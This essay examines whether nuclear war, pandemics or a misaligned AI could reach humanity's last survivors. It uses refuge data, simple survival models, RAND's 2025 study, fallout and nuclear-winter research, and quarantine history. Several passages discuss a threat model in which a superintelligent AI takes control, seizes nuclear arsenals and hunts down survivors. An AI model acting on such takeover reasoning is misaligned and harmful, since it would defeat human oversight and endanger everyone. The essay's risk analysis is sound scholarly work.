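# Adaptive pursuit, fire-and-forget weapons and the last human survivors

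## The argument about last survivors and three ways a threat could reach them

Human extinction means the death of the entire species. Researchers who study it distinguish it from global catastrophes, which may kill billions of people but leave some alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, point out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any remainder unable to feed itself or reproduce. They call this "a very high bar", even for several threats acting together. Whether a catastrophe leads to extinction therefore depends largely on the last survivors, the small number of people still alive after most of the killing is over, mostly in isolated or protected groups.

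*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks by how a catastrophe starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. A weapon that can kill billions of people may still have no way to reach everyone.

Some writers use that difference to rank AI above nuclear war and pandemics as an extinction risk. They argue that bombs and diseases leave survivors in bunkers and submarines, on islands and in remote communities, and that nobody then hunts them down. A misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) might do so if it were capable enough and had a reason to.

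One of the plainest versions of the argument is Murphy's (2021) *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*. ("Sardines" is slang for submariners.) Murphy posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He assumed longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh very heavily in what people do now. On that view, a disaster is far less bad if survivors rebuild over many generations than if no one survives, so whether a few hundred people in bunkers or submarines survive can change which risks take priority. Murphy thought an engineered pandemic might kill billions and bring down civilization, but was "extremely unlikely" to leave fewer than a few hundred or a few thousand survivors. By contrast, he thought a malevolent superintelligence, meaning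 an AI far more capable than any human, "could probably hunt everyone down".

He gives reasons why a disease would miss people but none for why an AI would find them. The academic paper he relied on, Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), says little more on this point. It groups runaway AI with alien invasion under "overkill" because such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This may well be right, but it is an assumption about what a very capable adversary could do, and both texts say "probably" without giving much argument for it.

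Murphy's post popularized the image of the last survivors being hunted, but its list of threats that would spare no one also includes some that involve no hunting. One is "gray goo", hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines that wreck all matter on the planet. Another is a nuclear war so extreme that it contaminates all land with radioactivity. Many people would survive such a war at first, but eventually everyone would die.

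In the replies, a commenter who works on biosecurity agreed that the point makes AI substantially more important than biological risk, at least for longtermists. A biomedical engineering student objected that anyone who released such a pathogen would almost certainly have done it on purpose, would know roughly how many people it would miss, and could plan in advance to track them down by conventional means and "finish the job". This objection is central to the argument because the people who released the pathogen could hunt survivors even if the pathogen itself could not.

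Any advantage Murphy attributes to AI applies equally to any attacker who stays alive and keeps looking for survivors. When another reader asked how likely the two risks were, Murphy answered that under longtermist ethics the difference in likelihood would have to be very large to matter. That answer works only if a pandemic's chance of ending in extinction is close to zero, and human attackers who kill the remaining survivors would raise that chance.

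### Who the last survivors would be

A refuge is a place, prepared or accidental, where a group has no contact with a threat and can sustain itself. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities a successful refuge needs. Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether the world should build more refuges and began by collecting figures on existing ones. The figures date from 1986 to 2014, and some come from companies that sell shelters.

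| Refuge | Published size | How long people could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | about 300,000, with room for all 7.6 million residents | 4.5 months of food |
| Shelters built by Radius Engineering | 1,100 by 2010; access for 10,000 people, by the company's estimate | 6 months to 5 years, by the company's account |
| Shelters planned by Vivos | 6,000 places, with one site complete | one year of food |
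| US nuclear submarines | 59 boats, with crews of typically over 100 | more than 90 days under water |
| "Largely uncontacted" peoples | over 100 peoples | indefinitely, without outside supplies |

At least nine countries also keep bunkers for their governments, though much about the American ones is secret. Beckstead had doubts about several of the listed refuges. People may not have time to get inside a bunker between a missile warning and the explosion. An all-male group of survivors also could not continue the species. Mount Weather, one of the American government bunkers, began as an all-male facility, and the US Navy did not plan to put the first women on its submarines until 2015.

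The isolated peoples look like the hardest to reach, but in one respect they are the most fragile. Beckstead notes that many of them lack resistance to diseases that people in most developed countries can withstand. Distance protects them from an epidemic, but if one reaches them, they are worse off than a city would be. However, they need no deliveries, while the occupants of every stocked shelter in the table must come out by a certain date.

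Variety among refuges also helps. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* argues that the number of islands and the diversity of their conditions raise the chance that at least one gives protection. The same reasoning applies to every refuge in the table. A submarine, a Swiss cellar and a forest community have different weaknesses, and a threat that works in only one way has to overcome every refuge.

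Beckstead concluded that purpose-built refuges would add little, partly because so many people would survive elsewhere. He wrote that infecting people in highly isolated places would take "a special effort", but he did not rule out that someone intent on killing everyone would make that effort. The student raised the same objection six years later.

### How few people could rebuild the species

Published thresholds for human recovery range from about a hundred people to a few thousand. Beckstead quotes Jason Matheny, who cites the economist Robin Hanson for the view that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Matheny adds that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. He concedes that a hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but considers that a small setback compared with extinction.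 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that "a few thousand people" could eventually revive the species.

Nobody has measured such a limit, and the founder figures are weaker evidence than they look because they describe only groups that succeeded. Settlers who starved left no descendants for geneticists to study. The founders of Polynesia also already had the skills they needed for their new life, which a hundred office workers leaving a shelter would lack. Hanson himself thought that a hundred people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to start again with hunting and gathering. He suggested populating a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) describes how survivors would fare as perhaps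 the largest uncertainty in its field.

The exact threshold, however, makes little difference to the question of reach. Out of 8.2 billion people, 100 is one in 82 million, and 3,000 is about one in 2.7 million. With either threshold, a threat has to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity before the survivors are too few.

### A formula for who is left

A simple formula shows why that last fraction is so hard to remove. It is an illustration and forecasts nothing:

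survivors = N × [u + (1 − u)s]

N is the world's population. The unexposed share, u, is the fraction of people the threat never reaches, however lethal it is. The threat reaches the remaining fraction, 1 − u, and s is the share of those people who survive. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 paper on regional resilience, makes a related distinction between exposure to a hazard and vulnerability to it.

If N is 8.2 billion, a pathogen that reaches everyone (u = 0) and kills all but one in 10,000 (s = 0.0001) leaves 820,000 people alive. Scientific American published the same calculation, in which a pathogen with 99.99% lethality leaves more than 800,000 alive. A pathogen that kills everyone it reaches (s = 0) but misses one person in 10,000 (u = 0.0001) also leaves 820,000 alive.

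If everyone is exposed, a city of a million has about a hundred people left and most villages have nobody, but those survivors have been exposed to the disease once and lived. If some people are missed, they may still live in intact communities, with their families, boats and gardens, but none of them has any known resistance, so the same disease could still kill them all the next year.

The formula also shows why the core of Murphy's argument is sound. As s falls to zero, the number of survivors falls to N × u, and greater lethality cannot push it lower. If a weapon misses one person in a million, those 8,200 people live, however deadly it is to the people it reaches.

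### Pursuit, duration and persistence

In military usage, a "fire-and-forget" missile guides itself to its target after launch. Here the term covers any weapon whose effects run their course without further observation or guidance by whoever released it. A pathogen can fit this definition even though it spreads from person to person and evolves along the way. Natural selection favours variants that spread well among the hosts they meet, but it does not direct infected people to an island the disease has missed.

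Adaptive pursuit means looking for survivors, learning from what failed and directing new effort at those who remain. It lowers u, because people the first attack missed become targets of the next. It can also lower s, because someone who recovered from a disease may not survive an attack by other means. A patrol that searches the same valley every spring without learning from its failures is pursuing people, but not adaptively, and it will never find those who moved to the next valley.

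Pursuit takes time, and a threat's operator may not have enough of it. Duration tolerance is how long the operator can keep going before it dies, gives up or runs out of means. Human attackers need food, grow old, quarrel and depend on supplies that their own attack may have destroyed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* claims that an AI that had taken control would be in "no hurry", but this assumes the AI has both control and the machinery to keep itself running.

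Persistence is how long a threat stays dangerous in the environment with nobody operating it. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* (2025) considers a "saturating" pathogen that replicates in the environment and permeates it, endangering people, animals and plants. Beckstead discusses the cobalt bomb, a proposed nuclear weapon that nobody is publicly known to have built. Its radioactive cobalt would take 5.26 years to lose half its strength. People in a shelter with one year of food would have to leave long before then, so the radiation could harm them without ever getting inside.

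These properties can occur separately. A gang of killers can pursue people adaptively for a month and then run out of fuel. Contaminated soil doesn't pursue anyone, but it may stay dangerous for longer than any shelter lasts. An operator with centuries to act gains nothing from the extra time if it never looks for the people it missed.

### What time does to isolated groups

The survivor formula gives a count at one moment. To follow the isolated groups afterwards, let h be the contact rate, the chance per year that a still-isolated group meets the threat. If contact kills the whole group, the expected fraction still isolated after T years is exp(−hT). At a contact rate of 5% a year, about 368 of 1,000 groups are expected to remain after 20 years, and about one after 138 years.

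Reducing 1,000 groups to one requires hT, the contact rate multiplied by the threat's duration, to reach about 6.9. At a rate of 5% a year, this takes 138 years. Doing it within five years requires a rate of about 1.4, which means finding three out of every four remaining groups each year. Adaptive pursuit raises h. Duration tolerance determines how large T can grow while an operator is searching, and persistence extends T after the operator has gone. A weapon with none of these properties stops early. If it stays dangerous for one year at a contact rate of 5%, about 951 of the 1,000 groups survive.

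Assuming a constant contact rate overstates how many groups an unguided threat would reach, because real groups are not equally easy to reach. If half of the 1,000 groups have a contact rate of 9% and the other half 1%, the average is still 5%, but about 126 groups remain after 138 years instead of one. Nearly all of them are from the half that is harder to reach, since the easier groups died early and the average rate among the rest fell towards 1%. An adaptive pursuer can counteract this decline by shifting its effort to the groups its earlier methods missed. I put more weight on this ability than on raw speed.

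 It is probably the strongest reason to think that intelligence matters for reaching the last survivors.

People also have children. If groups grow and divide at a yearly rate g, their expected number changes as exp((g − h)T), so it grows when g exceeds h. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. If each group splits whenever it doubles, a contact rate of 5% still brings 1,000 groups down to one, but this takes about 230 years. At a contact rate of 1%, the groups multiply faster than the threat finds them. A very small number of groups could still die out by chance, though in the standard model of random births and deaths, even ten groups would have only about one chance in a thousand of all dying out at those rates.

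The reasoning so far assumes that contacts are independent, so the death of one group is no evidence about whether the next will die. That assumption fails for a threat that changes conditions everywhere at once, such as a climate too hot for people. Having many varied refuges then helps much less, because a single change can kill the people in all of them in the same period.

### The design of the RAND study

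Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the idea that people are too hard to reach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They based the hypothesis on humans being too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed, which correspond roughly to s, N and u in the survivor formula. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate, leaving aside whether any AI would try. A collapse of civilization did not count. Vermeer says the team doubted the value of forecasts that put a percentage on extinction, so the study looks for possible routes without estimating their likelihood. One workable scenario would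 therefore refute the hypothesis, however improbable it was, but failing to find one would not prove it. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team found no plausible nuclear route, could not rule out a route through pathogens, and regarded heating by potent greenhouse gases as a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what part an AI would play in it.

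## Nuclear war: a weapon that strikes once

Nuclear war is the clearest case of a fire-and-forget weapon. Commanders pick the targets beforehand, most of the warheads explode within days, and the weather then determines where the fallout, cold and hunger spread. Such a war can kill the last survivors of the explosions only if these delayed effects are severe enough everywhere, for long enough.

### Why launching every warhead would probably leave survivors

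In Scientific American, Vermeer explains RAND's finding by supposing that an AI gained control of the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed countries, more than 12,000 warheads, and launched everything. He still expects some people to survive. Humans are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit them all. Fires in Earth's most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

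Rough arithmetic supports the point about dispersal. *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, gives a radius of about 2¼ miles for the zone of substantial building damage from a 100-kiloton explosion near the ground. That is an area of about 16 square miles, so 12,000 such zones, with no overlap, would cover about a third of one percent of the world's land. Ten times the explosive yield only doubles the radius, so if every warhead were a megaton, the figure would be about 1.3%.

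Because people crowd into cities, the share of people killed would be much larger than the share of land hit. A team led from Rutgers University estimated in 2022 that 4,400 warheads exploding over urban targets would kill 360 million people directly, about one in 19 of the population it studied. In the survivor formula, the explosions alone leave an unexposed share of roughly 95%.

The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker evidence. It suggests that a war would darken the sky less than the impact that killed them, but nobody knows how much soot it would take to starve every human being. It could be far less than the impact produced.

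### How fast fallout decays

Fallout is radioactive debris that falls from the cloud of a nuclear explosion. How much lands nearby depends on the height of the burst. According to FEMA, an explosion near the ground can pull thousands of tons of dirt into the cloud, and the most dangerous particles come down within hours. An explosion high enough for the fireball to clear the ground does more damage by blast and heat but leaves little local fallout. Because the worst fallout and the worst fires come from bursts at different heights, estimates of the two can't simply be added together.

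*Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's 1977 handbook on nuclear weapons, gives a rule for how fallout decays. For every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, the dose rate falls to about a tenth. The dose rate is about a tenth of its one-hour level after 7 hours, a hundredth after 49 hours (about two days) and a thousandth after 343 hours (about two weeks). The rule is accurate to within about 25% for those two weeks and to within a factor of two for roughly six months. After that, the dose rate falls faster than the rule predicts.

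Fallout fades this way because it is a mixture of more than 300 isotopes, most of them radioactive. The isotopes that decay fastest give off most of the early radiation and then disappear. After ten years, strontium-90 and caesium-137 account for about four-fifths of the remaining radioactivity. Each has a half-life (the time it takes half the atoms to decay) of about 30 years, so low-level contamination lasts for decades.

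Fallout can still be dangerous after two weeks, when its dose rate has fallen to about a thousandth of what it was at one hour. Glasstone and Dolan calculate that if all the fission products from one kiloton were spread evenly over one square mile of perfectly smooth ground, the dose rate after an hour would be about 2,900 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour. At that rate, someone outdoors would pass 800 rads, which FEMA labels lethal, in under 20 minutes. Two weeks later the rate would be about 2.9 rads per hour, and someone outdoors would reach 100 rads, the level at which FEMA expects illness, in about a day and a half. Real ground is rough and gives lower readings.

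But most of the danger comes early. A fixed patch of fallout delivers 80% of its total radiation, counting from one minute after the explosion, in the first day and 97% in the first 12 weeks. A submarine crew that stayed submerged for 90 days would surface to a dose rate about one ten-thousandth of the rate one hour after the explosion. The occupants of a Swiss bunker with 4.5 months of food would emerge to a slightly lower rate.

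Lethal fallout would also miss most of the land. Luisa Rodriguez, who examined for the Forethought Foundation whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would put lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian weapons now total closer to 2,500 megatons, so she scales the figure down to at most 7.5% of the hemisphere's land. The scaling is crude, and she points out that 95% of people live on 10% of the world's land, so the contaminated part could be home to billions.

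She also considers the world's 440 or so civilian reactors, some of which might melt down if nobody tended them. Chernobyl contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, and the contamination was lethal in only a much smaller part of that area. Australia covers nearly three million square miles and has one reactor.

### The cobalt bomb

Ordinary fallout decays too quickly to outlast the supplies in a well-stocked shelter. In 1950, on American radio, the physicist Leo Szilard described a bomb that would leave a longer-lived contaminant, radioactive cobalt-60. He meant it as a warning about where weapons development could lead. The cobalt bomb is still the best-known proposal for making a nuclear weapon's effects persist.

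Cobalt-60 has a half-life of about 5.27 years, so the fraction left after t years is 2^(−t/5.27). We can compare this decay with how long the refuges described earlier could hold out.

| Time since the explosion | Cobalt-60 remaining | Who would have to come out by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 97% | a submarine crew at the 90-day mark |
| 4.5 months | 95% | people in Swiss communal bunkers |
| 1 year | 88% | people in a Vivos shelter |
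| 5 years | 52% | people in the longest-lasting Radius shelters |
| 10 years | 27% | |
| 20 years | 7% | |
| 50 years | 0.14% | |

Radiation from ordinary fallout drops a thousandfold between the first hour and the end of the second week. Cobalt-60 would take about 52 years to drop by as much, ten times as long as the longest stay that any shelter company in Beckstead's survey claimed.

Longer-lasting contamination doesn't necessarily reach more places, though. The cobalt would have to settle almost everywhere, densely enough to kill, but wind and rain spread debris unevenly. Slow decay also makes the radiation weaker, since a given number of atoms with a long half-life gives off less per hour than the same number with a short one. People on lightly contaminated land might fall ill more often and die younger without dying out. A cobalt bomb would therefore make stocked shelters largely ineffective,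 but it would do much less harm to a remote community that the debris misses.

### Soot, cold and failed harvests

Nuclear winter can affect people beyond the reach of blast and fallout. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it could spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

The Rutgers team modelled how soot from a nuclear war would affect the food supply. It simulated six wars, each lasting a week, that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The five smaller wars were between India and Pakistan, and the largest was between Russia and the United States and its allies. The team used a climate model to calculate changes in sunlight, temperature and rain, then fed these into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. It used the changes at sea to drive a model of ocean fisheries. It assumed that people would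 eat all stored food in the first year and that international food trade would stop, then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
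| 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8 °C, and calories from crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The cooling is worst in the first few years and lasts about a decade.

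The damage is uneven. In the second year after the largest war, if farmers keep their livestock as usual, available calories fall by about 99% in China, Russia and the United States but by 67% in India. Australia does best. Wheat would supply almost half its calories once trade stopped, and in the simulations its spring wheat holds up well or improves. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, though both would probably receive large numbers of refugees.

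The famine figures are horrifying but far short of extinction. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, of whom about 1.4 billion would still have food. Even if everyone killed directly by the bombs were among those 1.4 billion, about a billion people would remain.

The estimate leaves out fallout, stronger ultraviolet light, killing frosts and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which makes it too optimistic. It is also too pessimistic in some ways, because it assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, that nobody builds greenhouses or grows food that needs little light, and that the dead still need to be fed. It is hard to say which group of errors matters more.

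The amount of soot may be a bigger uncertainty than anything about crops. FEMA considers firestorms unlikely in modern American cities because of their design and construction, but admits that researchers do not understand such fires well. If FEMA is right and the same holds elsewhere, the largest war might produce much less than 150 million tonnes of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, found uncertainty at every step between the explosions and their effects on society. It also warned that these uncertainties compound, so a famine estimate is always less certain than the soot estimate behind it. The review included no new modelling and did not assess the direct effects of fallout.

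More recently, a team led from Penn State modelled corn, the most widely planted grain, under several nuclear winter scenarios, according to the disaster-risk news site PreventionWeb. The team recommended preparing kits of seed for faster-growing varieties that cope better with cold, one of the adaptations the Rutgers team left out.

### Could hunger and collapse kill the rest?

People have disagreed for decades about whether nuclear war could cause human extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) objected that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist or even irrelevant. He thought it natural to expect unpredictable and catastrophic consequences if ten thousand thermonuclear weapons exploded almost at once.

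In the simplest extinction scenario, everyone starves. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview published by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a version in which farming fails across much of the world for ten years. The survivors can't work out how to grow or find other food in time, and the last of them die of hunger or cold.

Some historical evidence supports the worry about skills. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, more than a hundred well-equipped men who slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Expeditions also perished in much milder places, including Florida. Most people have never had to feed themselves without shops, and it would be hard to learn during a nuclear winter.

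Rodriguez nevertheless considers extinction "very unlikely" after a nuclear war that kills 90% of humanity, leaving 800 million people with ruined infrastructure and a severe winter. She estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already have many of the skills the explorers lacked. The cold would be milder in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator, so some farming could continue. Survivors could also live on leftover supplies during a "grace period" while they learned to fish or farm in new ways. She estimates that this would last from about a year to a decade or more, probably nearer the short end because people would fight over the supplies.

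Her case looks weakest on that last estimate. If the stores last only a year or two, they run out when harvests are at their worst. The survivors would then depend on whatever they could grow or catch in the third and fourth years. That would be hopeless for billions of people, but extinction would require the food to be too little for even a far smaller population. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left. To reduce the Rutgers team's remaining billion to 80,000, hunger, cold and violence would have to kill all but one person in 12,500. Australia alone has about 27 million people, and in the simulations it still grows wheat.

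Rodriguez also does a calculation with pessimistic assumptions. Suppose the 800 million survivors live in 800 groups of a million, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. (Her text gives the group size as 100,000, which would mean 8,000 groups and a far smaller chance.) With 80 groups of ten million, the chance rises to 45%, though it is hard to see why fewer than a few hundred people out of ten million would survive.

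However, the groups' fates would not be fully independent, because a nuclear winter would, as Rodriguez acknowledges, affect all of them at once. Suppose there were a 5% chance that the climate models had badly understated the cold and that no one anywhere could find enough food. The risk of extinction would then be at least 5%, whether the survivors formed 80 groups or 80,000. This is the pessimists' most serious argument. The uneven cooling in the simulations is evidence against such a worldwide famine, but it comes from the models whose accuracy is in question.

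Her confidence also rests on fairly quick research. She spent two or three hours on radiation and one or two on conflict among survivors, and she calls the whole analysis a first step. But the main reasons for optimism don't depend on fine detail. In the worst published famine projection, about a billion people still have food. The cold would ease within about a decade, and some survivors would live where crops still grow. Extinction through a single nuclear war looks very unlikely, though not impossible.

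A second attack could change that. Rodriguez set aside the possibility of another catastrophe following the first, but she did consider fighting among the survivors. She was most troubled by a scenario in which only a small part of the Earth remained habitable and all the survivors lived there. If they had all gathered in Australia, for example, one faction might use surviving nuclear weapons against another without realizing that it could make the continent uninhabitable for itself too. The attackers would be aiming at people the first war had missed, and would know where they were. If the survivors were scattered around the world in small bands, an attacker would first have to find each band.

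## A single pandemic and the communities that shut it out

Unlike a warhead, an infectious disease can spread to places that whoever released it never knew existed, because people carry it to one another. But it spreads only as long as people keep travelling and meeting, and illness, fear and death reduce both. As a pandemic kills more people, fewer remain to carry it to the last survivors.

### Why an epidemic usually stops early

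Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R0, to describe how readily a disease spreads. *The shape of the contact–density function matters when modelling parasite transmission* defines R0 as the number of new infections that one infectious individual causes in a population where everyone else is susceptible. In the simplest model, R0 = βN, where N is the population size and β measures how easily the infection passes between any two members. If R0 is above one, the number of cases grows at first, and if it is below one, the outbreak dwindles.

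Suppose 1,000 people live near enough to infect one another, β is 0.003, and the disease kills everyone who catches it. The first case infects about three people. When only 500 people remain uninfected, each new case infects 1.5 on average, and when 333 remain, each infects about one. Ecologists call this level the threshold host density, below which each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

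Infections continue after the number of uninfected people falls to 333, because many people are already ill by then and infect others before they die. In the standard model, the fraction of people who never catch the disease, x, satisfies x = exp(−R0(1 − x)). For an R0 of 3, x is about 0.06, so about 60 of the 1,000 people survive, although the disease kills everyone who catches it. In the survivor formula they count as unexposed, even though they lived through the epidemic and may have done nothing to avoid it.

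Separation has the same effect without the deaths. If the 1,000 people move into ten camps of 100 that have no contact with each other, R0 within each camp falls to 0.3. If an infected traveller then reaches a camp, the resulting chain of transmission infects, on average, fewer than one of its 100 people.

This example assumes that people in smaller groups have proportionally fewer contacts. That may be right for strangers in a market, but a family still eats together however many of its neighbours have died. If each infectious person meets about the same number of others in a small group as in a large one, transmission is "frequency-dependent". *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* explains that R0 then stays constant as the population shrinks, so there is no threshold density. A disease with an R0 of 3 and no recoveries could kill an entire camp, but someone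 would still have to carry it to the next camp before everyone in the first one died.

### How a disease can wipe out a species

The simplest models predict that a parasite will always die out before its host. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (de Castro and Bolker, 2005) reviews the theoretical exceptions and compares them with reports from the wild. The factors in extinction that those reports cite most often are a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, meaning another host species or a medium such as water where the pathogen survives when its victims are few. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) draws on that review and adds a third factor, transmission that does not fall with host density.

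A small population can die out by bad luck. If a disease has a 90% chance of killing each animal, independently of the others, a group of ten has about a 35% chance of losing every member. For a group of 1,000, the chance is practically zero.

Tasmanian devils show why ecologists worry about frequency-dependent transmission. Devils can spread a facial cancer by biting one another, especially when mating, and they may keep seeking mates however rare they become. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that the cancer might therefore have no threshold, although its authors knew of no pathogen confined to a single host species that had driven that species extinct. The cancer still threatens the devils, but McCallum and colleagues report that the animals' genes linked to resistance have since evolved rapidly.

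Reservoirs make extinction more likely because other hosts keep producing infections while the vulnerable species dwindles. McCallum and colleagues report that Hawaii lost a dozen or more land bird species around 1900, about when scientists first found avian malaria there. Several of the remaining species now live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. Reservoirs also helped a skin fungus wipe out dozens of amphibian species.

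Disease caused 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of animals and plants, or less than 4%, according to a count cited by McCallum and colleagues. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the evidence often disappears with the species. Two native rat species on Christmas Island died out within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Scientists could link a parasite to their disappearance only because museums held specimens from before and after the black rats came.

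Chance alone is very unlikely to wipe out a human population of 8.2 billion, though it might wipe out the people of one island or the survivors of an earlier disaster. A reservoir is the more serious concern, because it could keep a disease going after the people who might have spread it were dead. But humans, unlike the Hawaiian birds, can defend themselves by closing the harbour when they hear that a disease is coming.

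### The two Samoas in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 tested this defence in two neighbouring groups of islands. Western Samoa, now the independent country of Samoa, lost 19–22% of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. American Samoa, which the United States governed, began a strict quarantine of arriving ships on 23 November 1918. Influenza did not arrive until 1920, and the territory recorded no deaths from it among its roughly 8,000 inhabitants. At Western Samoa's death rate, between 1,500 and 1,800 of them would have died.

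McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, found records of border controls for 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions. Four jurisdictions met the paper's definition of strict quarantine, which required officials to monitor all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore.

| Place | Quarantine | Influenza arrived | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
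|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| New Caledonia | strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | July 1921 | under 10 |
| Tasmania | strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | none that was systematic | about October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 1918 | 190 |

In Fiji and Tahiti, officials let passengers who seemed well go ashore without quarantine. Something similar happened in Alaska, although it was remote and its government had several weeks' warning. According to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, a health officer at Cape Nome released a steamship's passengers early because he saw no symptoms, and the territory's first death followed.

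These comparisons don't fully explain why the quarantined places did so well. Crowding, poverty and existing immunity may have differed between the islands, and the records are too poor to separate their effects. The virus may also have become milder by the time it arrived, though McLeod and colleagues found little good evidence for that. If it did, American Samoa benefited from the delay, and a disease that stayed as deadly would have killed many people there in 1920.

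Most of the maritime quarantines of 1918 failed worldwide, *Back to the Future* reports, either because they began after the virus arrived or because infected travellers got past them. Distance alone protected hardly anyone in the South Pacific. McLeod and colleagues could find only one area, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands in Fiji, with no reported arrival of influenza between 1918 and 1922. All four quarantined places eventually had influenza too.

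Over several years, then, the contact rate for Pacific islands was high, and it has probably risen since. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* reports that by 2009 commercial airlines flew to every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn. American Samoa shows that people can cut the rate to almost nothing for more than a year if they act in time. But nobody was trying to raise it again. The ships that might have carried influenza to the islands came to deliver passengers and cargo, and their captains weren't searching for ports with lax health controls.

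### The places that kept COVID-19 out

A century later, several governments tried the same thing on a far larger scale. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) studied two that succeeded for about two years, China and the state of Western Australia, neither of which is an island. The figures below are official counts up to 18 January 2022, when the Omicron variant was already spreading through the rest of Australia.

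| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.39 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.34 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.08 |
| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.08 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.90 |

The American death rate was about 750 times that of Western Australia, where the figures work out to about nine deaths among 2.7 million people. Official counts miss many infections, and outside observers suspected China of underreporting its deaths. One independent estimate put China's infections at nearly 150 times the official number, but even that infection rate was about a seventieth of the estimated American one.

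China's success is more surprising than Western Australia's, because the pandemic began in China and the country has 14 neighbours and the world's longest land border. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, the authorities tested more than 280,000 residents. Western Australia had the advantages of distance, a small population and long experience of keeping out pests and diseases. It kept exporting iron ore and was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20.

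Baum and Adams distinguish "open" refuges, which allow some interaction with outsiders, from "closed" ones, which allow none. China and Western Australia shut out most travellers but kept trading, so both were open. Their experience shows that a large population can keep a disease rare without sealing itself off. It is weaker evidence about a sealed community, which would be better protected from infection but would have to meet all its own needs.

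Both places eventually let the virus in, but under very different circumstances. Western Australia relaxed its border rules slightly in February 2022, and Omicron, which spread more easily than earlier variants, began to circulate. The state reopened fully on 2 March. By then most people had been vaccinated, and the government judged that further isolation would do more harm than good. China kept its policy through a deadly surge in Hong Kong and a lockdown in Shanghai so strict that it caused food shortages, then abandoned it that December. Baum and Adams concluded that only a closed refuge might work against something as infectious as Omicron.

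In a far deadlier pandemic, a government without a vaccine would have much less reason to reopen. Baum and Adams expect a more dangerous disease to make people more determined to keep it out, although it could also disable the staff who run the quarantine if it got in. A deadlier disease might therefore reach fewer communities, because frightened people would close their borders sooner and keep them closed longer.

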